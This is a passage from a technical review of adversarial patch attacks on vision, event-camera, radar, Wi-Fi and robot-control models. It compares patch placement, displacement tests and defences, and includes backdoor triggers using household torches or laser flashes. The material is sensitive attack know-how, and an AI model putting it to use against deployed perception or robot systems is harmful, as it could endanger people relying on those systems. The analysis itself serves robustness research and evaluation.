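where φ is a pose parameter such as an angle, the integral runs from α to β, and S_c(φ) is the success rate at φ of the patch that targets class c. The measure averages success over the whole range of poses and then over the set C of target classes. A patch that always worked within 60° of facing the camera and never beyond it would score 0.67 on a test range of ±90°.

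The attacks on a ResNet-50 used patches for 15 target classes, sorted beforehand into five easy, five medium and five hard. Each pose was tested on 320 images, with the patch at random coordinates. The table gives mAST for the narrowest and widest training ranges.

| Pose parameter | Training range | Easy targets | Medium targets | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw (turning away from the camera) | 0° → ±60° | 0.34 → 0.52 | 0.26 → 0.47 | 0.06 → 0.07 |
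| Roll (rotation within the image) | 0° → ±180° | 0.08 → 0.81 | 0.06 → 0.49 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Distance (arbitrary units) | 7 → 4–10 | 0.31 → 0.67 | 0.22 → 0.57 | 0.04 → 0.20 |

Wider training ranges helped most with roll. A patch optimised without rotation succeeded almost every time when upright, at least for easy and medium targets, but failed as soon as it turned. With yaw, success fell to nearly zero by 70° whatever the training range, probably because a flat patch looks very narrow from that angle. Wider ranges of yaw or roll made almost no difference for hard targets. For medium targets, mAST was about the same with a roll range of ±90° (0.50) as with ±180° (0.49).

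Lennon and colleagues and Fendley and colleagues both found that optimising a patch over a wider range of rotations raised its average success but lowered its peak. Lennon and colleagues nevertheless present the benefit of wider ranges as a contrast with Fendley and colleagues, who had called such patches jacks of all trades and masters of none. In the tests by Lennon and colleagues, medium-target patches optimised over all rotations succeeded between 40% and 80% of the time at every angle, compared with nearly 100% for upright patches that had never been rotated. An average such as mAST does not show this loss, which matters to an attacker who can control the patch's angle.

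### Choosing the location together with the content

An attacker who controls the patch's location can search for the most effective one instead of averaging over many. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, optimise both the location and the content of the patch for each image to maximise the classifier's error. After every update to the content, their algorithm tries moving the patch a few pixels up, down, left and right, and keeps the move that increases the error most. This takes four extra runs of the classifier per step, so a faster version tries only one random direction. They built the attack mainly to produce training examples for more robust classifiers.

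A faster alternative is to choose the location first. *InfraQR* (2026), an attack on models that interpret infrared images, slides a plain grey square along the image's edges, keeps the position where it disrupts the model most, and then optimises the patch's content. Li and Ji (2021), in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, object to this kind of search because the best place for a grey square may not be the best for the finished patch. They instead train a second network that takes an image and outputs a pattern and its coordinates together.

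In Li and Ji's untargeted tests on face recognition, with patches covering 5% of the image, this network fooled the classifier on 88.4% of attacked images, compared with 86.0% for a grey-square search and 56.3% for Karmon and colleagues' random-location method. On ImageNet, the figures were 99.7%, 99.2% and 97.8%, respectively. Choosing the location therefore mattered much more for faces than on ImageNet, and choosing it jointly with the content did only slightly better than the grey-square search. Li and Ji gave the other methods only 50 optimisation steps, which may have lowered the random-location attack's success rate.

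Dutta and Zhang's 2025 attack also chooses a location for each image before it optimises the content. It scores every position by how much the region contributes to the correct answer, according to Grad-CAM, and by how well its texture would hide changes from people. It then alters the pixels at the best position to raise the target class's score and lower the correct class's score, with a penalty for visible changes. On 1,000 ImageNet images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, patches covering 14% of the area made it output the target class, "toaster", 99.5% of the time. Brown and colleagues' method reached 99.1% at the same size, so the new attack's main gain was concealment. When 28 people compared attacked and clean images, they picked out the attacked one only 4.2% of the time. Shrinking the patches to 2% of the area reduced success against Swin Base from 99.4% to 72.2%.

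When attackers can't see inside the model, they have to find a good position for the patch by trial and error. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Wei, Guo et al., 2022) uses reinforcement learning to search for the patch's position and content together. *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches* (Wei, Ruan et al., 2023) reports that the best positions are similar across models, so an attacker can learn a distribution of good positions on one model and use it to speed up the search on another.

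In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) search over a patch's location, content and size, and enlarge the patch only when progress stalls. They suppressed the most confident detection by the object detector YOLOv5 in 77.5% of images. A version without clues about promising locations, such as closeness to an object, did slightly better, at 78.9%.

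### The "translation-invariant attack"

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, describe an attack that adds a faint perturbation to the whole image, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. It is meant to fool networks that the attacker has no access to. The method is neither a patch that works anywhere nor an attack on translation-invariant networks, though its name could suggest either.

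A perturbation computed on one network often fails on another because the two networks rely on different regions of the image. Dong and colleagues therefore optimise the perturbation over many slightly shifted copies of the attacked image. The image and the perturbation shift together, whereas Brown and colleagues move the patch over a fixed image. Computing a separate gradient for each shifted copy would be slow, so Dong and colleagues compute one gradient and average shifted copies of it, giving less weight to larger shifts.

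This shortcut assumes that a network responds almost identically to an image and a copy shifted by up to 10 pixels. Dong and colleagues support the assumption by showing that the error averaged over 1,000 images changes smoothly with the shift. An average can change smoothly even if many individual predictions flip, and Azulay and Weiss found such flips after one-pixel shifts. The shortcut still worked in practice when Dong and colleagues computed perturbations on four ordinary networks and tested them on eight defended ones. Adding the averaging step to the strongest existing attack they tried raised the mean misclassification rate from 62% to 82%.

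## Patch attacks on an event-camera gesture classifier

Büchel and colleagues attacked a small network trained on DVS Gesture, a kind of classifier that is likely to rely on position. They computed one patch for each of the eleven gestures and measured how often each patch made the network predict its target gesture. When they moved a patch to a distant part of the frame, the network mostly predicted whichever gesture people normally make there.

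### The network and the patches

The network is a spiking version of LeNet-5, an early convolutional design, and its five layers have 8, 8, 8, 64 and 11 channels. LeNet-5 normally ends in fully connected layers, which work like a flattened head. The network classified 84.2% of the test data correctly, about ten percentage points below the original system of Amir and colleagues. Its inputs were 200-millisecond slices of recordings in which each gesture lasts about six seconds. Such a short slice shows only part of a wave or a circle, so position may be an even stronger cue here than in the full recordings.

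Büchel and colleagues computed the patches following the method of Brown and colleagues. For each target class, they went through the training slices one by one, pasting the patch at a random position and adjusting the patch until the network's confidence in the target reached a preset threshold. They skipped slices that belonged to the target class. A patch for an event camera must also specify when events occur, so they divided each slice into steps of half a millisecond. The patch specifies which of its pixels produce an event at each of 400 steps.

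The researchers kept the patches within the area where the gesture takes place, both when computing them and when testing them, to simulate what they call effective realistic attacks. As a control, they used random patches of the same size, in which every pixel had a 50% chance of producing an event at each step.

The attack was tested in a computer simulation and on Speck2b, a SynSense prototype chip that runs spiking networks directly in hardware. Both tests added the patch's events to existing recordings. No camera filmed a physical patch, so the results don't show whether a flickering light could reproduce those events precisely enough.

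### Success by target class

An attack counted as successful if the slice belonged to a class other than the target and the network classified it as the target with the patch in place. The success rates must exclude slices that already belonged to the target class. Those slices make up about one eleventh of the data, so counting them as failures would have capped every rate at about 91%, but one patch reached 99%.

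| Target class | Optimised patch, simulation | Optimised patch, chip | Random patch, simulation | Random patch, chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand clap | 90.3% | 94.0% | 18.8% | 43% |
| Right hand wave | 99.0% | 89.0% | 80.7% | 76.8% |
| Left hand wave | 89.8% | 94.1% | 77.0% | 72.2% |
| Right hand clockwise | 87.3% | 81.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Right hand counter-clockwise | 79.7% | 65.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Left hand clockwise | 49.7% | 35.9% | 3.6% | 9.0% |
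| Left hand counter-clockwise | 51.5% | 43.8% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Arm roll | 63.6% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Air drums | 79.1% | 82.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Air guitar | 92.3% | 87.3% | 12.6% | 0% |
| Other gestures | 64.7% | 66.8% | 16.6% | 17.7% |

In simulation, the optimised patches succeeded 77.0% of the time on average across the eleven targets, compared with 19.1% for the random patches. The network's ordinary errors explain very little of either success rate. Without any patch, the network misclassified 15.8% of slices. If those errors were spread evenly over the ten wrong classes, each class would gain only about 1.6% of the slices from other classes.

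The patch for the right hand wave was the most successful, but it was also among those that gained least from optimisation. Random events in the same area produced the same classification 80.7% of the time. The gap between optimised and random patches was even smaller for the left hand wave, at 13 percentage points. An attacker who wants either classification therefore hardly needs access to the network's gradients.

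The results for the right arm's two circle gestures, which share one part of the frame, are much stronger evidence that a patch's content matters. Random patches never produced either answer, while optimised patches produced them 87.3% and 79.7% of the time, so the network can't be deciding by position alone. Position seems to narrow the choice to a few gestures, and the pattern of events then selects one. The patches for the left arm's circles succeeded only about half the time, and the paper doesn't explain why the two arms differ.

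The random patches matched the optimised ones in size but probably not in their number of events or their timing. If they used the same half-millisecond steps, each of their pixels produced about 200 events per slice. A block of 10 by 10 pixels would then add 20,000 events, about twice as many as a typical slice contains. The random patches also spread their events evenly over time, whereas most events in the optimised patches came in a burst at the start. A closer control would shuffle an optimised patch's events within the same area and time span. Without it, it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the burst and how much from the detailed pattern.

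### A puzzle about where the patches were

The random-patch success rates for the two waves can't both come from the same random patches placed by the same rule. Suppose the test set has 100 slices from each class, or 1,100 in all. A rate of 80.7% for the right hand wave means that about 807 of the 1,000 slices from other classes received that label. A rate of 77.0% for the left hand wave means that 770 slices were labeled as that gesture. These add up to 1,577 slices, but the test set has only 1,100, and each receives a single label.

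The tests for different targets must therefore have differed in some way, most likely in the patch's position. According to the paper, each patch was "randomly placed within the area of the original gesture", which most naturally means the gesture in the recording. But the results are easier to explain if patches targeting the right-hand wave were placed on the side where that wave usually appears, and patches targeting the left-hand wave on the other side. Random events on either side would then usually be classified as the wave that appears there, and seldom or never as the circles that appear in the same place, which matches the table.

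If this reading is right, the success rates were measured with patches in places that already favoured their targets. The same patches might do considerably worse at random positions across the whole frame, where Brown and colleagues tested theirs.

### Arm roll on the chip

The optimised patches' average success rate fell from 77.0% in simulation to 67.7% on the chip. More than half of the total drop came from the arm roll patch, whose success rate fell from 63.6% to 5.0%.

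Büchel and colleagues attribute this failure to the burst of events at the start. The chip handles events one after another and has limited capacity, so it did not process the whole burst. They argue that the missing events made the patch hard to distinguish from a hand clap, a similar gesture in the same central part of the frame. The results for random patches are consistent with this explanation. When the target was "hand clap", these patches succeeded 18.8% of the time in simulation and 43% on the chip, so the hardware seems to have made the classifier more likely to label central activity as a hand clap.

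They suggest limiting the number of events in a patch so that the chip can process all of them, but they do not report testing this. They found that patches computed with coarser time steps worked much worse on the chip, which operates with microsecond precision. An attacker therefore has to get the timing right to produce an answer other than the default for a given place.

### Moving the gesture and moving the patch

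The network no longer recognised a recording of a right hand wave after the researchers substantially shifted or rotated it. When they moved a patch far from where the gesture is expected, the network mostly gave a different wrong answer, usually the gesture expected at the new location. They conclude that the network "heavily relies on the spatial location of the gesture".

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The paper gives no distances, success rates or numbers of slices for either observation, so "mostly" could mean 55% of attempts or 95%.

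The observation about the right hand wave is the weaker of the two. Rotating a recording changes the direction of the movement as well as its position, so a failure after rotation is weak evidence about position. A large shift can also push part of the arm out of the frame. It would help to know how the network classified the shifted wave. "Left hand wave" would mean that position outweighed the shape of the movement, while "other gestures" might mean only that the network did not recognize the shifted recording.

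Büchel and colleagues optimised the moved patch for one area and then tested it outside that area, where its content had never been adjusted to the network's responses. That alone can make a patch fail, as when Karmon and colleagues' single-location patches stopped working after a shift of one pixel. But in that experiment the original answer came back, whereas here the network output the gesture that belonged to the patch's new location. A mismatch between content and location wouldn't produce that pattern by itself, but a classifier that uses the location of events as evidence for a given gesture would, as in the three-position example.

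It is unclear whether the moved patch's content still had any effect. Random events at the new position might have triggered the local gesture just as often, and the results for the two waves suggest that in some places they would. The paper doesn't report results for a matched random patch at the new position, which would answer this, or for a patch re-optimised there, which would show whether the attacker could still trigger the original target gesture.

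Büchel and colleagues advise designers to consider larger, position-invariant networks if the hardware allows. A network's size doesn't determine whether it is invariant. Speck2b has 327,000 neurons and supports pooling, so a small network with a pooled final layer might fit on it. The researchers didn't train an invariant network for comparison, so their experiments don't show whether one would resist patches better.

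Translation invariance doesn't guarantee the same output when only the patch moves, but an invariant network should not favour the gesture that usually occurs at the patch's new position. The results suggest that random events on the right would probably be much less effective at producing "right hand wave". The optimised patches for circles might lose much less of their effect, because they depend on a particular order of events.

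### Adversarial training

The same paper tests a defence called adversarial training, in which the network sees attacked inputs while it learns. The version used here, TRADES, penalises the network when an attack changes its output:

L_rob = L + (β/B) D_KL( f(x_adv) ; f(x) )

L is the ordinary training loss, x is a clean slice, x_adv is an attacked copy of it, and f gives the network's output. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two outputs differ. B is the number of slices processed together, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

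The researchers tested the trained networks with SpikeFool, their other attack. SpikeFool computes a separate perturbation for each slice and aims to cause any misclassification by changing as few events as possible, anywhere in the frame. The success rates below include only slices that the network had classified correctly before the attack.

| Strength of the penalty (β) | Test accuracy | SpikeFool's success rate | Median number of changed events |
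|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 79.23% | 98.19% | 438 |
| 0.01 | 81.36% | 98.78% | 511 |
| 0.05 | 75.27% | 97.65% | 1,434 |
| 0.1 | 73.16% | 95.46% | 1,316 |

With the strongest penalty, SpikeFool had to change three times as many events (1,316 instead of 438), but it still succeeded 95.46% of the time. The network's accuracy also fell by about six points. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.1 lowered accuracy but did not increase the number of events the attack had to change.

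The researchers never tested the adversarially trained networks against patches, so these figures don't show how well the training defends against them. Tripling the number of events an attacker needs is useful when the attacker wants to add as few as possible. A patch attack doesn't limit the number of events within the patch's area, and the paper notes that its patches add far more events than SpikeFool does. The training also does nothing to make the network ignore position, since the clean and attacked copies of a slice show the gesture in the same place.

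SpikeFool's behaviour gives some hints about the role of position. It often added events in small clusters in key areas, which the researchers attribute to the network's tolerance of scattered noise. In a separate analysis of the wrong answers it produced, many gestures became "other gestures", but left hand waves most often became "left hand clockwise", a gesture on the same side of the frame. The easiest way to change the answer was apparently to change the kind of movement and leave its position alone.

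### Attacks from the edge of the frame

An attacker can lower a gesture classifier's accuracy by adding events away from where people gesture. In *DVS-Attacks*, Marchisio, Pira and colleagues (2021) trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on DVS Gesture and reached 92.04% accuracy on 264 test recordings. When they switched on every pixel on the frame's border, in both polarities and for the whole recording, accuracy fell to 9.85%. Always giving the same answer would score about 9%, so the border events may have pushed almost every recording into one class, though the paper doesn't list the wrong answers.

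Their "dash attack" is closer to a test of position, because it varies only the position of the active pixels. It keeps two neighbouring pixels constantly active, starting in a corner, and checks whether the network's answer is now wrong. If not, it moves the pair to another place near the edge and tries again. This reduced accuracy to 0%, so for every recording there was some position where activating two of the frame's 16,384 pixels was enough to cause a wrong answer.

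The training rule for the final layer may explain this. It changes weights only where there is activity, and Marchisio and colleagues note that the subject usually occupies the centre of the frame, so the weights for the edges may have received little correction during training. However, these attacks depend on unnaturally busy pixels, and a filter that removes pixels with too many events restored most of the accuracy. The researchers got around some versions of the filter by moving the active pair of pixels before it exceeded the limit.

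In *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2025) later computed a universal attack, a single sparse pattern of events spread over the whole frame and the whole recording. They call it a patch, but it has no position that could be changed. They report an average success rate of 87.6% on DVS Gesture and compare it with the 77% reported by Büchel and colleagues. The comparison is misleading because Raptis and Stratigopoulos count any wrong answer as a success, while Büchel and colleagues required one particular wrong answer.

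### Backdoor triggers in different places

In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the network learns to give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears. An adversarial patch instead exploits what a network has learned from ordinary data. If a trigger works in a given place, the network can learn to use events there, but an ordinarily trained network may not already do so.

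*Sneaky Spikes* (2023) compares square triggers placed in the top left, middle and bottom right of DVS Gesture recordings. Some triggers stayed still, and others moved two pixels sideways in each of 16 frames. A still trigger had to cover about 10% of the frame to work, and in the corners it could then succeed nearly 100% of the time. The effect of position depended on polarity. A moving trigger that started in the middle reached 100% success with two of the four polarity settings. At the bottom right, a trigger that only blanked out events worked when still but failed when moving.

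The proposed explanation is that a trigger is easier to learn where it contrasts with the activity around it. This differs from the position dependence in Büchel and colleagues' network, where the position itself favours a class. The experiments also tested each trigger in the same place, or along the same path, as in training. A displacement test would train the network with a trigger in one corner and then present it in another.

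In *Flashy Backdoor*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2024) moved from digital triggers to real light. Their first trigger, fixed in the top left corner, varied greatly in success between runs when it covered 10% of the frame. A trigger that filled three of the 16 frames succeeded every time. They therefore made the physical trigger a flash that fills the camera's view, repeated with short gaps because an event camera stops responding to steady light.

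The flash came from a household torch or a laser pointer. The torch had to be about 20 centimetres from the camera, but the laser gave the same trigger from different positions and distances because its light reached the whole sensor. Moving a small flickering patch within the scene, by contrast, would shift its events to other pixels.

### Timing, radar and Wi-Fi

A gesture classifier that no longer depended on position would still depend on timing. In *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property*, Dipu, Miah and colleagues (2026) attacked DVS Gesture networks by changing the times of at most 10% of events, without changing any event's pixel or polarity. The attack changed the answer for 81.56% of the recordings that a convolutional spiking network had classified correctly. This rate varied greatly with the network's design, from 34.06% for a spiking residual network to 98.67% for a recurrent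 one. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor on the same principle, leaving the event count at every pixel unchanged.

Radar-based gesture recognisers are open to an attack similar to those from the edge of the frame. *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (2021) describes an attack that alters only the padding, the filler frames that bring a recording to the required length. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) reports that the frames containing the gesture are left unchanged. The attacker exploits a part of the recording where the network should find no evidence.

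Wi-Fi gesture recognition infers movement from the way a body disturbs radio signals between a transmitter and several receivers. In *WiAdv*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022) attacked one such system, Widar3.0, from several locations with a second radio that imitates the reflections of a chosen gesture. Across 15 volunteers and three rooms, two versions of the attack produced the chosen gesture in 73.64% and 70.35% of attempts. These averages cover only the pairs of real and chosen gestures for which the search had found a strategy, 19 of 30 for one version and 28 of 30 for the other.

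When Zhou and colleagues put the attacking radio in three different places around the user, the mean success rate stayed at around 70%, and it was highest where nothing blocked the path to the receivers. The attack imitates Doppler shifts, the small changes in frequency that a moving body causes, by changing the phase of the relayed signal at a chosen rate. That rate doesn't depend on where the radio stands, so moving the radio leaves the false shifts largely intact. In contrast, moving a patch in front of Büchel and colleagues' network changed which gesture the patch was evidence for.

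## Displacement tests: moving the patch or the input

When Büchel and colleagues moved their patches, the classifier mostly predicted the gesture expected at the new location, but moving a patch can't by itself show whether its content still matters. A full displacement test compares the results of shifting the clean input, moving the finished patch, re-optimising the patch at the new position, and placing a matched random patch there.

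### Four comparisons

An experimenter may want to know how a patch optimised for one position performs at another. Shifting the clean input, with no patch present, can show that the classifier's prediction depends on position, but an unchanged prediction gives no information about patches.

Moving the finished patch tests whether the same content works at the new position. Re-optimising it tests whether the attacker's method can find any content that works there. The matched random patch measures how much harm comes from merely disturbing that part of the image.

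The three-position gesture classifier scores each gesture by the motion at that gesture's position, so moving a clean clap from the centre to the right changes the answer to "right wave". A patch with 2 units of motion produces "right wave" on the right and "left wave" on the left, and so does random content with the same amount of motion. Re-optimising the patch can't produce "right wave" from the left, because motion there raises only the "left wave" score. But an attacker who accepts any wrong answer succeeds on both sides.

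| Result at the new position | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The moved patch succeeds and the random patch fails | The content works in both positions |
| The moved patch fails and a re-optimised patch succeeds | The first patch's content fits only its own position, and the model is vulnerable at both |
| The moved patch and the random patch both produce the class that usually occurs there | The model uses position as evidence |
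| The random patch causes as many errors as the moved patch, in no particular class | Covering or disturbing that spot is enough |
| The moved patch and the re-optimised patch both fail | The attacker has little influence from that position, or the optimisation was too weak |

Experimenters can recognise the third pattern only if they record which class the model predicts, because an untargeted success rate can stay at 100% while the prediction switches from "right wave" to "left wave".

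### What else changes when a patch moves

Moving a patch changes which part of the image it covers. If the patch hides a dog's head, a classifier may no longer label the image "dog", whatever the patch looks like. *InfraQR* kept this effect constant by placing several competing attacks at the same position, chosen with the grey square, so differences in their results come mainly from the attacks' content and optimisation.

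*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) uses control patches for a similar purpose. In tests with weather effects, optimised patches lowered a vehicle detector's mean average precision from 34.15% to between 6.38% and 13.50%. This score falls when the detector misses vehicles or raises false alarms. The control patches generally lowered it less, so occlusion and placement explain only part of the drop.

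Moving a patch over a still image changes its position in the frame and also its position relative to the object, which can affect even a translation-invariant classifier. An experimenter can test the effect of position in the frame alone by shifting the patch and the object together.

The image borders and the sampling grid can also affect the results. A patch in a corner lies next to the padding on two sides, so an optimiser can adapt the patch to the zeros there, and the patch loses that advantage when it moves to the centre. Even a one-pixel move changes how the patch lines up with the positions where the network samples its feature maps.

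Finally, the patch may never have been optimised for the new position, in which case its failure there is weak evidence about the model. The same problem affects other changes in viewing conditions. In *MotionPatch* (2026), an attack on object detectors in driving scenes, leaving motion out of the optimisation lowered the success rate by 25.12 percentage points. A patch optimised over many locations is a better test of the model. If it works in some of those locations and fails in others, the failures are less likely to be due to a gap in the optimisation.

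### Shifting universal perturbations

Whether an attack still works after it is moved also depends on whether it was made for one image or for many. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested this with faint perturbations of the whole image rather than patches. They attacked a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten groups, such as birds, dogs and cars. They computed a separate perturbation for each of 256 test images, and universal perturbations meant to work on any image. All the perturbations were designed to make the model answer "bird".

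The researchers then shifted each perturbation while keeping the image still. After shifts of more than eight pixels, the ordinary perturbations produced "bird" only 10% of the time, which is chance level for ten classes. If about a tenth of the sampled images showed birds, the network would have answered "bird" just as often with no attack. The universal perturbations kept some of their effect after shifts of various sizes. Pixels shifted off one side reappeared on the other, but the results were similar without this wrap-around.

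Park and colleagues had not shifted any images while computing the universal perturbations, so the procedure did not directly prepare them for a move. They explain the result with a short argument. Write δ for a universal perturbation, x for an image and T for a shift. Since δ works on most images, it should also work on the shifted image Tx, so the classifier gives the target class for Tx + δ. Shifting this whole sum back gives

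T⁻¹(Tx + δ) = x + T⁻¹δ.

If the classifier is roughly translation-invariant, it gives the same answer before and after a shift, so when δ fools it on the shifted image Tx, the perturbation T⁻¹δ also fools it on the original image x.

Apart from edge effects, moving a patch right over a still photograph gives the same result as moving the photograph left under a still patch and then shifting the whole image right. A perfectly translation-invariant classifier must therefore give the same answer in both cases. That answer may still differ from the one before the move, because the patch now has different surroundings. Karmon and colleagues' single-image patches failed after a shift of one pixel, but this failure alone does not show that the network used position as evidence.

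The failure of a universal patch is more informative because the patch can't depend on the details of one image. This holds only if shifted images still resemble the images on which the patch works. That assumption is reasonable for varied photographs but much less so for DVS Gesture, where right-hand waves usually occur on the same side of the frame.

If both conditions hold, invariance helps the attacker, because a universal patch that works in one place should work almost anywhere. A classifier that depends on position may force the attacker to compute a new patch for each place. This only increases the computation the attack needs, unless re-optimisation also fails.

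### TAPDreamer: moved and re-optimised patches on a robot controller

*TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared moved, re-optimised and random patches at the same four positions. The target was FastWAM, a world action model, which is a robot controller that learns both how a scene will change and how the robot should act. Because FastWAM is not a classifier, the researchers measured how often the robot still completed its task, so a low task success rate means a strong attack.

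The attack needs only the model's publicly available image encoder, which turns camera pictures into features. The patch measures 81 × 81 pixels and covers about 6.5% of the combined picture from two cameras. Starting from random pixels, the optimiser makes 500 small updates to push the encoder's output as far as possible from its output without the patch. The optimiser uses only six frames, all from one task. The attack is untargeted, meaning the attacker doesn't choose what the robot does instead.

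The researchers optimised a patch in the upper left corner of the external camera's view, then copied it unchanged to the other three corners. They also optimised a new patch in each corner. Each success rate covers 2,000 trials, with 50 trials for each of 40 simulated tasks. Without a patch, the robot succeeded in 97.65% of trials.

| Corner | Random patch | Upper-left patch, unchanged | Patch re-optimised there |
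|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 81.45% | 0% | 0% |
| Upper right | 97.55% | 93.50% | 0% |
| Lower left | 96.20% | 94.85% | 0% |
| Lower right | 93.80% | 95.00% | 0% |

The moved patch was nearly harmless. It did about as much damage as random pixels in the same corner, and slightly less in the lower right. But the model was completely vulnerable in each of the four corners to a patch made for that corner. An evaluator who tested only the moved patch would have concluded that three of the corners were almost safe.

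The random patches show why the control has to be in the same position as the attack. A random patch in the upper left lowered the success rate by about 16 points, but one in the upper right had almost no effect. Compared with the upper-left control, the moved patches would have seemed to help the robot.

When Lu and colleagues increased the adversarial patch's area from 3.35% to 3.96% of the picture, the robot's success rate fell from 65.60% to 3.85%. With random patches of the same sizes, it fell only from 90.80% to 89.25%, so random pixels don't explain the attack's strength either.

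The reason the moved patch failed is less clear. An attention layer in the encoder works on a grid of 14 × 28 cells, each covering 16 × 16 pixels of the picture. The researchers moved the patch by 143 pixels, one pixel short of nine cells, so its alignment with the grid changed along with its position. The patch also lay against different edges of the view. A move of 128 pixels, exactly eight cells, would have kept the alignment and helped separate these explanations.

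The patch's surroundings are a less likely cause. Lu and colleagues averaged the patch's effect on the encoder's features over scenes from one task and compared this average with the effect in scenes from other tasks. The median cosine similarity was 0.981, where 1 means that two changes point in exactly the same direction. The patch thus had almost the same effect whatever the scene contained, although all the scenes came from similar camera set-ups. The encoder itself probably responds differently when the same content appears in another position or lines up differently with the grid.

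### How attention spreads the patch's effect

The patch in *TAPDreamer* covers a small area but changes features throughout the picture. In an attention layer, the output at each position includes a weighted mixture of information, called values, from all positions. The weights determine how much each position contributes.

Lu and colleagues measured the squared change in the encoder's features and calculated what share of it lay outside the patch's area. With the optimised patch, the share was less than 1% before the attention layer, 71% after it, and 79% in the encoder's final output. With a random patch, the share in the final output was only 1.3%. In the attention layer's output, the optimised patch added nearly the same change at every position outside its area.

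To test whether attention caused the spread, the researchers ran the encoder on the patched picture but used the attention weights from the unpatched picture. About a third of the total change in the features remained, as did about a third of the change in the robot's actions. Restoring the values instead gave almost the same result. With a random patch, neither step made a noticeable difference. The optimised patch therefore seems to need to change both the information its region contributes and how strongly other regions draw on it.

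A patch that affects the whole picture from one position may still fail in others. This patch changed distant features when it was in the upper left, but its content did almost no harm in the other corners.

### PatchMap: testing thousands of positions

Testing a patch only in an image's four corners can't show where in the image a classifier is most vulnerable. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, presented PatchMap, a dataset of a classifier's predictions with patches at thousands of positions. They took ready-made patches from the *ImageNet-Patch* collection by Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) and moved each one across ImageNet photographs in steps of two pixels. They used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the classifier and resized the patches without otherwise changing their content.

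The table shows the share of images for which at least one position changed the answer. It includes only images that the network classified correctly without a patch.

| Patch size | Share of a 224 × 224 image | "Plate" patch | "Guitar" patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 pixels | 5.0% | 84% | 94% |
| 25 × 25 pixels | 1.2% | 79% | 82% |
| 10 × 10 pixels | 0.2% | 69% | 71% |

For comparison, the largest "plate" patch changed ResNet-50's answer in 39% of cases when placed at random. An attacker who can try every position therefore succeeds much more often, even with the same patch.

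The figures are weaker evidence about the effect of the patches' content, because Kimhi and colleagues count any change of answer as a success, although Pintor and colleagues designed the patches to produce particular classes. Covering a dog's head might change "Tibetan terrier" to another breed, whatever the patch's pattern. It would rarely produce a target class such as "electric guitar", so counting only the target class would have reduced this problem.

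The number of attempts also matters, because a sweep gives every image up to 12,544 chances to fail. Shifman and Weiss showed that shifting some photographs by one pixel is enough to change the classifier's prediction. Kimhi and colleagues did not test a matched random patch in every position, which would show how much of the 69% for the smallest "plate" patch comes from its content.

They also tested a quick way to choose a position without access to the classifier. A separate segmentation network estimates how likely each pixel is to belong to an object rather than the background, and the method puts the patch where these estimates have the highest sum. The success rates below are for the 50 × 50 "plate" patch and again count any change to a correct answer as a success. "Random" refers to the patch's position, not its content.

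| Classifier | Random position | Position chosen by segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39% | 46% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 36% | 39% |
| ResNet-18 | 57% | 63% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 48% | 55% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 37% | 43% |

The average gain for the four classifiers without adversarial training is 6.5 percentage points, although the paper reports 8. Adversarial training reduced the gain on ResNet-50 from 7 points to 3, but barely reduced the success of randomly placed patches.

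Kimhi and colleagues chose this method because they expected a patch to do more harm when it covers the pixels that identify an object. Moving the patch in their comparison therefore also changes how much of the object it hides, so the comparison doesn't show whether the classifier is more sensitive to some parts of the frame than to others. Averaging the success rate at each position over images whose objects lie in different places could show this. Kimhi and colleagues define an average of this kind, but their main results are for the best position in each image or for a placement rule.

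The journal version, also titled *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025), suggests that a patch sometimes acts as an extra object, so covering the real object adds nothing to the attack. It also notes that distinctive parts, such as a dog's head, are especially vulnerable. Both explanations are plausible, and tests with random patches would help show where each applies.

Both versions of the paper describe a 10 × 10 patch as covering about 2% of the image, but 100 of 50,176 pixels is 0.2%. The reported number of classifier runs also varies within the paper, from 100 million to 150 million. But the 50,000 images and ten patches described in the text would require about 19 billion runs at three sizes.

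The journal version gives a more plausible account, with 2,000 images and two patches. With three sizes and 12,544 positions, that makes 150 million runs, or about 118 million without the positions where part of the patch would fall outside the image. The shares of images for which a patch fooled the classifier at some position therefore probably come from no more than 2,000 images.

The journal version also reports that, on 50 images, steps of two pixels gave the same results as steps of one. It attributes this to ResNet-50's first layer, which moves its filters two pixels at a time. But that two-pixel stride is a reason to expect differences, because moving the patch by one pixel changes how it lines up with the filters. The overall success rates may match even if the results for individual images and positions differ.

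### Placement relative to objects

The next test changes a patch's position in the scene rather than in the frame. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) attacked five robot controllers with a patch lying on a table. During optimisation, the patch was always beneath the first object the robot had to move. They then moved the patch, unchanged, to three other places on the table.

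With one version of the patch, FastWAM completed 35.25% of its tasks when the patch was under the object, and between 76.00% and 85.25% when it was elsewhere. Without a patch, it completed 95.50%. Each figure covers 400 trials. The other four controllers also failed much more often when the patch was under the object.

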